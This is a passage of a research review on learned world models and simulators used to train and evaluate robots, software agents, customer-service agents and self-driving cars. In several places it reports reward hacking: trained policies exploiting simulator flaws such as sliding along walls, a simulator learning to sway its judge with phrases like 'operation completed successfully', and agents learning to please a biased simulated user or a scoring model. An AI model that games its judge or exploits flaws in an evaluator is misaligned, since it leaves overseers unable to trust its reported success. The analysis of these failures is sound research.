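Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success in RoboTwin. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut success from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the change. This figure may somewhat exaggerate the models' errors, because the team chose pairs where RoboTwin's success rate changes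 sharply. A model that showed the same collapse at a slightly different angle would count as having missed it. Still, an engineer could not rely on any of these models to predict how far a bottle can turn before the policy fails.

For the benchmark's two real tasks on a G1 humanoid robot, the team reports agreement on types and stages of failure, not on success rates. With only four policies per task, those correlations vary widely. A2World, for example, scored 0.51 for types of failure when the robot swept up rubbish and −0.21 when it collected clothes. The clearest failure of prediction so far therefore comes from a comparison with a hand-built simulator, not a real robot.

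### Why a good evaluator can be a bad place to train

In nearly all these tests, the policies learned from recordings or in some other environment. They had no opportunity to adapt to the learned simulator's mistakes, so those mistakes affected them more or less by accident. Reinforcement learning inside the simulator, by contrast, favours policies whose success the simulator overestimates (see the section on theory). Even if simulated and real success correlate highly for the tested policies, the simulator could still greatly overestimate the success of policies trained inside it.

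*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) studied robots trained in a hand-built simulator to navigate to a point indoors. The policies had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which gave them shortcuts that don't exist in reality. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, but it rose to 0.844 after the team changed the simulator's settings. Paired evaluation exposed the flaw because the tested policies had learned to exploit it during training, whereas a policy that avoided walls might not have revealed it.

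The early WorldGym result is worrying for the same reason. A model that overestimates how well unfamiliar actions work can still rank existing policies correctly. But reinforcement learning tries unfamiliar actions and repeats those that score well, so it may learn actions that succeed only in the model.

Training also requires finer comparisons. An evaluator may have to distinguish a policy that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time, whereas a single training update might change the success rate by a fraction of a percentage point. By the formula for r above, errors that hardly affect the first comparison could hide the difference in the second. In practice, some of the error cancels because two nearly identical policies are usually affected by the same flaws in the simulator, but it stops cancelling when an update changes how much the policy benefits from a flaw.

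*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) shows how much a simulator's errors can lower a trained policy's success rate in the real world. The team trained one policy in a world model and another in a version of the model they had repaired with simulated examples of different actions taken from the same state. Each policy then made 50 attempts in each of four real scenes, with matching object positions and an operator who did not know which policy was running. Success rose from 46.0% with the original model to 76.5% with the repaired one. The largest gain, from 14% to 62%, was in a two-step task with a cup and a banana.

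A simulator that evaluates policies poorly can still be useful for training them. Ctrl-World's correlation in the test by Zhang and colleagues was only 0.17, yet it was one of the two best simulators for training in *WorldArena 2.0*, which also used RoboTwin as its reference. The two studies used different tasks and adapted the model separately, so the contrast may be partly accidental. It is still plausible, because a policy can learn a better grasp from a simulator that scores other policies inaccurately, especially if engineers test the policy in the target environment and stop training when its performance drops.

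Engineers would learn more about training from paired evaluation if it included policies from several stages of training in the simulator, because they could then see when policies begin to exploit the simulator's errors.

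## Language models that simulate software, websites and people

Many AI agents work entirely through text. They type commands into a terminal, call a company's booking system, or read a web page as a list of its buttons and links. A language model can simulate such an environment by reading a description of it, the history so far and the agent's latest action, then writing the reply the real system would give. The agent, a second language model, reads the reply and chooses its next action. At the end, a judge scores the attempt and an algorithm such as GRPO updates the agent, as in World-Gymnast.

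Text is easier to simulate than video in some ways. Logs record every action exactly, and a language model has already been trained on a great deal of code and documentation. The main difficulty is that a short or empty reply can hide a large change in the environment's state.

### A deleted file that comes back

Suppose an agent has to delete two files of rough notes from a folder and then display a report in the same folder. The table compares a real terminal with a faulty simulator.

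| Command | Real terminal | Faulty simulator |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` (list the files) | notes1.txt, notes2.txt, report.txt | The same |
| `cat report.txt` (display the report) | Total: 4210 | The same |
| `rm *.txt` (delete every text file) | No output | No output |
| `cat report.txt` | No such file or directory | Total: 4210 |

The last simulated reply looks right because it repeats what the file contained earlier. To reply correctly, the simulator has to infer that `rm *.txt` also deleted the report, and keep track of this even though the terminal printed nothing. A judge who reads only the transcript would mark the attempt as a success. Reinforcement learning would then make `rm *.txt` more likely, and on a real computer the agent would delete the report. A false error message also does harm, because the agent learns to avoid a command that works.

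In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model with no special training simulate ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent succeeded at 97% of the tasks in the simulation, but when the team replayed its actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded. The same agent succeeded at 93% when it played the real game directly. In one case the agent tried to "put" a box of tissues somewhere, although the game accepts only "move". The simulator reported that the box was in place and stayed consistent with this mistake for the rest of the episode, so a search for contradictions would not have found the error.

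The team's remedy, Trace2Env, gives the simulator a reference compiled from old logs and a separate record of the current state. Software checks each proposed change before adding it to the record. With Trace2Env, 85% of the tasks succeeded on replay. In SciWorld, a text game set in a science laboratory, success on replay rose from 45% to 60%, still well below the 85% the agent achieved in the real game.

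A record of the state helps only if the model updates it correctly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models could predict a tool's reply to an agent and the resulting state, given the full current state and the tool's code. All seven predicted the state almost perfectly when it didn't change. The results for one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, show how it performed when the state did change.

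| Changes to the state | Reply exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

With three to six changes, at least 68% of the predictions combined a correct reply with a wrong state. An agent would not notice the error until a later action depended on it. The test is somewhat harsh, since the models answered without extended reasoning and an exact match can depend on details that a model may have no way to know, such as the clock time. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task predicted states better than all seven models tested.

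### Accurate replies and accurate episodes

Language models simulate an environment much better after training on recordings of it. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on recordings from five text environments. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model's replies exactly matched the real ones, along with the consistency ratio. This ratio is the agent's success rate when its actions from the simulation are replayed in the real environment, divided by its success rate when it acts there directly.

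| Environment | Best result from an untrained model with three examples | After training | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science laboratory) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (puzzle stories) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | One reply only |

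The TextWorld figure understates the model's accuracy, because a reply can describe the right situation in different words. The more open-ended environments also needed more data. Accuracy in the first three levelled off after about 20,000 recorded episodes. In WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 samples.

Even at 99% accuracy per reply, about 40% of 50-step episodes would contain at least one mistake if mistakes were independent. The consistency ratios suggest that many mistakes don't stop the agent's plan from working, perhaps because they concern objects the agent never uses. Mistakes matter more in WebShop because the simulator has to invent search results for a whole catalogue. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. WoVR helps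 robots in a similar way by starting rollouts from real camera frames.

The simulators were also less reliable for agents unlike GPT-4o, which generated their training data. In one SciWorld test, the weaker GPT-4o-mini had a consistency ratio of only 0.49. Training the simulator on the same number of episodes from four different agents, not including GPT-4o-mini, raised the ratio to 0.81. Reinforcement learning often starts with a weak agent that makes unusual mistakes, so a simulator trained only on competent behaviour may give wrong feedback early in training, when correct feedback matters most.

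### Qwen-AgentWorld

A much broader simulator comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained a single model to simulate seven kinds of environment: terminals, programming tools, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers, and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to other software. The model describes screens in structured text instead of drawing them. The team used more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments and trained the model in three stages:

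1. Continued pretraining teaches it to predict the environment's replies. The team adds texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, and mostly ignores routine replies that only repeat the request.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples teaches it to reason about an action's effects before it writes the reply.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards it for replies that a judge model rates highly.

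The judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier events, realism and completeness. It requires an exact match only where the history determines the answer, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written. An unpredictable detail, such as the number the operating system assigns to a program, only has to look valid. Programs that check for specific correct answers supply a tenth of the reward. They are needed partly because the simulator learned to sway the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully".

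In the final test, the judge compared 2,170 simulated replies with real ones. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, with 397 billion parameters, scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 for its base model. GPT-5.4, the best of the other models, scored 58.3. Web search was the hardest environment, with a top score of 37.8, because web content keeps changing and the facts have to stay consistent over many searches.

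Qwen-AgentWorld did less well on a separate set of automatic checks, passing 67.1% and coming fourth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. Some of these checks tested whether a terminal reply reflected an earlier change, as in the deleted-file example. Qwen-AgentWorld passed 51% of those, and the best model passed 56%.

Long and colleagues later ran the terminal part of the judge's test on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 55.8 by itself, about 2 points more than GPT-5.4, and 65.4 with Trace2Env. For this task, keeping better records seems to help more than switching to a newer general-purpose model.

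### Training agents in Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo and colleagues used the simulator to train agents with reinforcement learning, then tested the agents on real software. In one experiment, they simulated 4,000 tasks for OpenClaw, a platform for personal assistants that handle email, files and scheduling. None of the simulator's training data came from OpenClaw. Training in the simulator raised the agent's score on one real benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0. Training with an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator did not improve the score, which was 47.8.

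For agents that use MCP tools, simulation helped much more when the simulator received detailed instructions.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice in simulation | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| After practice without special instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| After practice with special instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The instructions described the hidden state, such as the contents of a database and who had permission to change it. They also specified when the simulator should return errors or incomplete results. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from more accurate replies and how much from harder practice.

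The claim that simulation can beat real-environment training comes from a web search experiment. Researchers built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of invented facts, and had the simulator answer searches about them. Because the facts were invented, the agent couldn't already know the answers and had to search for them. The fictional settings also kept it from learning false facts about the real world. The simulator had to write search results that hinted at an answer without giving it away.

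On WideSearch, which tests agents on filling in tables with information from the real web, the agent trained in simulation improved from 34.0 to 50.3 within the first 60 training steps. An agent that started from the same model but trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same number of steps. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two agents learned about opening pages. The agent trained in simulation increased the pages it opened per task from 2.5 to 4.0, because the simulated search results never contained enough information, while the other agent dropped from 2.5 to 1.5 because real search results often did.

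This is good evidence that practice in a simulator can transfer to real software, but weak evidence that simulation is better in general. It covers one benchmark and a short period of training. The two agents also must have practised on different questions, because the answers to the fictional ones don't exist on the real web. Engineers could probably teach the same habit with a real search engine by shortening its results before the agent sees them. The simulator seems to have helped because its results were deliberately less informative than a real search engine's, rather than because they were accurate.

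Training a model only to predict replies, with no practice at acting, also made it a better agent. This training raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 33.4 to 46.2 on WideSearch and from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Dreamer 4 showed the same pattern in Minecraft.

### DreamGym

DreamGym, from Meta, simulates environments less literally. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, argue that training data need to be varied, informative and causally sound, but not perfectly realistic. Their simulator, with 8 billion parameters, describes a web page as a short list of its elements, without the underlying code. Before each reply, it retrieves similar recorded steps and reasons about what the action would do. It also judges whether the agent has succeeded, and generates variations of tasks that the agent completes only some of the time, because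 such tasks are the most useful for GRPO.

The team trained three small language models as agents. The table shows their average success rates in the real environments after training with GRPO.

| Practice | New real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

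Practice in DreamGym was about as good as real practice for online shopping and somewhat worse for household tasks. On WebArena, a set of realistic websites, it nearly doubled the success rate, but the agents still failed almost nine times in ten. WebArena is hard to reset between attempts, which put real practice at a disadvantage. The zero in the table does not count the recordings of real use that the simulator learned from.

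The most useful result is in the last row. In WebShop and ALFWorld, agents that practiced in simulation and then took 5,000 real steps did better on average than agents trained on 80,000 real steps alone. No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. *DynaWeb* (2026) describes a related method that also trains web agents on imagined rollouts but adds recordings of real experts to keep training stable.

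### When to simulate software that already exists

Engineers can often run the real software instead of simulating it. A container, an isolated copy of a computer system, executes `rm *.txt` exactly and at almost no cost, whereas a language model must generate every line of output and may get it wrong. Zuo and colleagues say that lower cost is not their reason for simulating. But simulation can save time when the real system is slow. Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym cut training time on WebArena by a factor of three to five.

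Simulation makes more sense when practice would have side effects. An agent that learns by trial and error on a live website might delete someone's data, and nobody can restore the site to the same starting point for each attempt. Other systems are unavailable for practice because their owners won't share them, although logs of their use may exist. Trace2Env is designed for this case, and Long and colleagues built its terminal version from only 20 recorded sessions.

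A simulator can also produce rare events on request. One of Qwen-AgentWorld's training examples includes an instruction to simulate an installation that downloads completely and then fails because the disk is full. This is convenient, but engineers can often cause the same failure in a container by limiting its disk space.

A language model can instead write a program that imitates the real system. The program runs the same way every time and keeps a deleted file deleted. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge these advantages but consider the approach impractical for search engines and many live services. That leaves language models to simulate the systems that are hardest to copy, and engineers will also find it hardest to check a simulator's accuracy on those systems.

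### Simulated customers

AI agents learning customer service increasingly practise on customers simulated by language models. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that simulated users, first used to test agents, are now used to train them through reinforcement learning. But simulated users don't behave much like real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 language models with 451 people. All of them played customers dealing with the same agent in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. Each model's score, out of 100, is the average of six measures of how closely it matched people: its style, how much information it gave at a time, how it handled clarification, how it reacted to mistakes, how it rated the agent, and how often the agent succeeded with it. Groups of people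 compared with one another scored 92.7. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their information at the start and were rarely unsure of anything. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while real people were more likely to complain. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The models also rated the agents too highly, with GPT-5.1 overrating how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

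An agent trained on such customers would get no practice at some of the hardest parts of the job. In one *UserProxyBench* example, the simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent doesn't have to find out what it needs to know. The most common failure of this kind barely affects the reward, because the task still ends successfully.

Results also depend on which model plays the customer and which people it simulates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing this model changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The study also compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent did better with simulated customers than with real people on moderately difficult tasks, and worse on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of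 African American and Indian English.

The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues were also following written instructions, and someone who has really missed a flight might be even less patient. Both studies tested existing agents, so they don't show how much worse an agent would serve real customers after training on simulated ones. That may depend on flaws in the simulated users that current tests miss. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examined four sets of tests for simulated users. None of them detected a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback, even though this changed the agents' scores and rankings. With a bias like that, reinforcement learning could teach an agent to please the model that plays the customer.

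## Driving simulators and general world generators in company use

Most of the experiments in the previous sections compared an agent that practised in a learned simulator with one that did not. Companies that use learned simulators for their products seldom publish such comparisons. Their announcements and demonstration videos are good evidence that a system exists and that engineers use it, but they give little indication of how much it helps.

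### Generated roads for robotaxis

In February 2026, Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced the Waymo World Model. It is built on Genie 3, a general world generator from Google DeepMind that turns a text description into a scene a user can move through. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) that its cars' sensors would record. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

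The British company Wayve had already published a driving world model, GAIA-1, in 2023. But according to Waymo, most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own road recordings, so they have limited ability to simulate events its cars have never encountered. Starting from general video instead is also how the robot projects answered the circularity objection.

Engineers can control a scene by giving the simulated car different driving commands, changing the layout of the road and traffic, or describing the weather and time of day in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. A version that needs less compute runs longer scenes, such as a car negotiating a narrow lane.

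Engineers can change the driving commands in Waymo's model to replay a recorded drive with a different decision. A common alternative, 3D Gaussian splatting, reconstructs the recorded street from its images, but parts of the picture are missing when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo's model fills in those parts convincingly. This is more useful, but engineers can no longer spot missing data by looking for holes in the picture, because an invented side street looks as solid as a recorded one.

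Waymo reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in simulation. It doesn't say how many of the simulated miles used the new model, or whether training in it improved the cars' driving. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the model to help it expand to more markets.

### Why rare events are useful to generate and hard to check

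Let λ_k be the number of times per mile that a car meets an event of type k, and f_k the probability that it handles the event badly. The total rate of failures per mile is then

Σ_k λ_k f_k.

If one type of event occurs once in 50 million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered it about four times so far. To show reliably that a software update had cut f_k from 20% to 10%, engineers would need about 200 encounters with each version. That would take 10 billion miles per version, 50 times the distance Waymo's cars have driven. No company can measure such an improvement on the road, so the case for generating these events is very strong.

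The same scarcity makes the generated events hard to check, because four recordings are too few to show how such encounters usually unfold. Running more simulations doesn't help. If the car fails in 20 of 1,000 generated encounters, the simulated failure rate is 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points, but the real rate could still be 20% if the simulator makes the event too easy. Generated scenes also don't show how often the event happens, so λ_k has to come from another source.

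How much this matters depends on the event. If an elephant is standing in the road, the car mainly has to detect a large obstacle and brake, and the physics of braking is ordinary. The simulated camera and lidar data have to be realistic, though there are probably very few real lidar scans of elephants on roads to compare them with. In a tornado, the wind pushes the car and throws debris at it, and a realistic funnel cloud doesn't show that the model simulates those forces correctly. Generated scenes therefore seem better suited to testing whether a car recognises something strange than how it copes with unfamiliar physics.

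Engineers could check part of this by withholding events that Waymo has recorded. For example, they could remove every wrong-way driver from Waymo's own training recordings, have the model generate some, and compare these with the withheld recordings. Sun and colleagues did much the same with hurricanes. A fuller test would be closed-loop, meaning that the driving software reacts to the generated scene and the scene reacts to the car. Engineers would then compare how often the car brakes hard, gets stuck or has a near miss in simulation and on similar real roads. Waymo's announcement doesn't include results from either test.

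### How other drivers react

One of Waymo's intended uses is to ask whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of giving way. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done. If h is the history, a is the car's action and b is the other driver's response, then

p(crash | h, a) = Σ_b p(b | h, a) · p(crash | h, a, b).

The last factor depends mostly on speeds and distances, which a simulator can get right. The first involves human behaviour, and the recording shows only how the other driver behaved when the Waymo car gave way.

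A simulator can get the other driver's reaction wrong in two ways. If it replays the other car exactly as recorded, that car can't respond to a manoeuvre that wasn't in the recording, so it may drive straight into the Waymo car and make confident driving look too dangerous. If the simulator instead learns from traffic in which people nearly always brake in time, it may make everyone brake, and confident driving looks too safe. Suppose real drivers fail to brake 5% of the time and simulated ones 0.5%. The simulator then understates conflicts by a factor of ten, and a policy trained in it would learn to push into gaps.

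Waymo's layout control lets engineers specify how other road users behave. This is a good way to test the worst case, in which another driver doesn't brake at all, but it doesn't show how likely that case is. Waymo doesn't explain how other drivers choose their actions when no engineer specifies them.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), which announced the general model underlying Waymo's simulator, lists complex interactions between several independent agents as an open research problem. Waymo's further training on real traffic may have reduced this weakness. In an interview for heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder said he sees the greatest potential of world models in teaching robots to understand unpredictable human behaviour. A model would have to simulate people much more reliably before it could teach that.

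### From Genie 3 to Genie 4

Genie 3 generates a world one frame at a time, 24 times a second, from the description, the frames so far and the user's latest input. It keeps no explicit 3D map, so if a user walks back to a building after a minute, the model has to recover the building's appearance from earlier frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. Some caution about these limits is warranted because Genie 2 could nominally run for up to 60 seconds, but Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reports that it often started to hallucinate much earlier.

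*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of Genie on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Five months earlier, heise online had listed moving people and ambient sound among the things Genie could not yet do.

It is less clear whether worlds now stay consistent for longer. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move, like real life*, reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, gives around a minute of continuous interaction, less than the few minutes announced for Genie 3. These figures probably measure different things, such as session length and how long the model's memory lasts, and none comes with a description of a test.

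| | Genie 3 (August 2025) | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous interaction | A few minutes | Around a minute |
| Consistency | Several minutes, with visual memory of up to one minute | Up to two minutes (Gangwar) |
| Controls | Movement, plus text prompts that change the world | Keyboard and mouse for movement and camera, plus text prompts |
| Limits the company lists for both | Interactions between several agents, exact real places, legible text | The same |
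| Other limits the company lists | Few actions that an agent can perform directly | Drift in visual details and objects, inaccurate sound |

Google DeepMind notes that drift gets worse as a simulation runs longer, after several complicated prompts, and when the user moves around the scene. Most agents have to move around. An agent that practises where objects change while they are out of sight could learn not to rely on its memory, which it would need in a real kitchen. These limits also make it hard to accept the claim in Google's *Project Genie* that Genie 3's consistency allows it to simulate "any real-world scenario".

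The biggest change for training agents may be the role of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gangwar says Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated prompt into steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. This should help Genie 4 simulate long chains of events, much as the planning step in K2V improved the physics of an existing video model.

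A simulator that is given the intended outcome of a task may generate that outcome even when the agent's actions would not produce it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that Genie 3 was not given the agent's goal and simulated only the results of the agent's actions. In a robotics experiment with Genie 4, by contrast, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for the robot's task and passes the steps to the simulator as captions. If a caption describes a lemon going into a bowl, the simulator may show it going in even when the robot's grip is poor. For this reason, Hafner and colleagues did not give the task to the part of Dreamer 4 that predicts frames.

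Google DeepMind calls the result an "infinite playground for robotics simulations", but as described, the simulator receives the robot's actions as captions rather than motor commands. The simulator in the Veo robot study received the robot's planned poses, which is closer to what is needed for training.

### SIMA 2 in generated worlds

The best evidence that an agent can learn in a Genie world comes from *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025). SIMA 2 is a Gemini model trained to play 3D games. It sees only the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing, then from reinforcement learning in games and research environments.

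The team first placed the finished agent in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds that it had never encountered, where it could follow instructions to walk to particular places. This shows that skills learned in games can carry over to generated worlds, but the team gives only examples and no success rates.

In a second experiment, the agent practised inside Genie 3. The team used urban worlds for training and natural worlds only for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom. Another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success, and the agent then trained on its own scored attempts. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural tasks.

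The gains in natural worlds are encouraging because they show that the agent did more than memorise city streets. But Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds, and Gemini supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so an agent could improve on both sets merely by learning to exploit a quirk of either model. The tasks also mostly involved navigation, which depends less on contact and forces than handling objects does. The SIMA Team calls the experiment a preliminary example, which is fairer than "major milestone", the phrase in Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025).

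The team ran a better test in ASKA, a Viking survival game left out of the agent's original training, where the agent practised in the game itself using the same method. At first the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually passed all of them by Gemini's scores. A version that also practised on tasks Gemini invented could build a shelter within an hour when people told it what to do. The game determines whether a shelter exists, so that result doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement. The self-improvement method therefore works in at least one environment that no model generated. The paper does not report whether practice in Genie 3 made the agent any better at ASKA or at controlling a robot.

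### A stepping stone to general intelligence?

Google DeepMind presents these generators as a key step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. The reason, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, is that an agent could train in an unlimited variety of worlds, whereas games and hand-built simulators are limited in number. Eric Hal Schwartz objects in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone' to AGI*, that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean that AI understands the real one.

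The objection is right about the demonstrations, because the tests of physics showed that a model can produce realistic video or accurate predictions without having learned the underlying laws. But DeepMind's argument requires only that practice in generated worlds makes agents better elsewhere, and imperfect worlds might be enough for that. Domain randomisation already trains agents this way, by varying the settings of an imperfect simulator.

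Variety helps only with errors that differ between worlds. Suppose that every generated world shares an error b, and that each also has its own independent error with variance σ². Averaged over N worlds, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/N.

Adding more worlds shrinks the second term but not the first. An agent that practises in thousands of worlds, some with too much friction and others with too little, should learn to be careful. But if objects tend to change in all of them when out of view, the agent will learn the same mistake however many worlds it practises in. The drift that Google DeepMind reports could well be an error shared across worlds, since it affects Genie worlds in general.

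Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model. This doesn't imply that a good world generator will produce a general agent, so the theorem supports DeepMind less than it might seem to.

A transfer experiment could settle most of this disagreement. Of three copies of the same agent, one would practise in generated worlds, another would practise for the same number of steps in ordinary games, and the third would get no extra practice. Researchers would then test all three on new tasks, first in a game whose own rules determine success and later on a real robot. If the first copy did best, it would have learned something in the generated worlds that the second had not learned in existing simulators. Repeating the experiment with ten, a hundred and a thousand generated worlds would directly test the argument about variety, because DeepMind's case for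 AGI requires the gains outside Genie to keep growing as the number of worlds increases.
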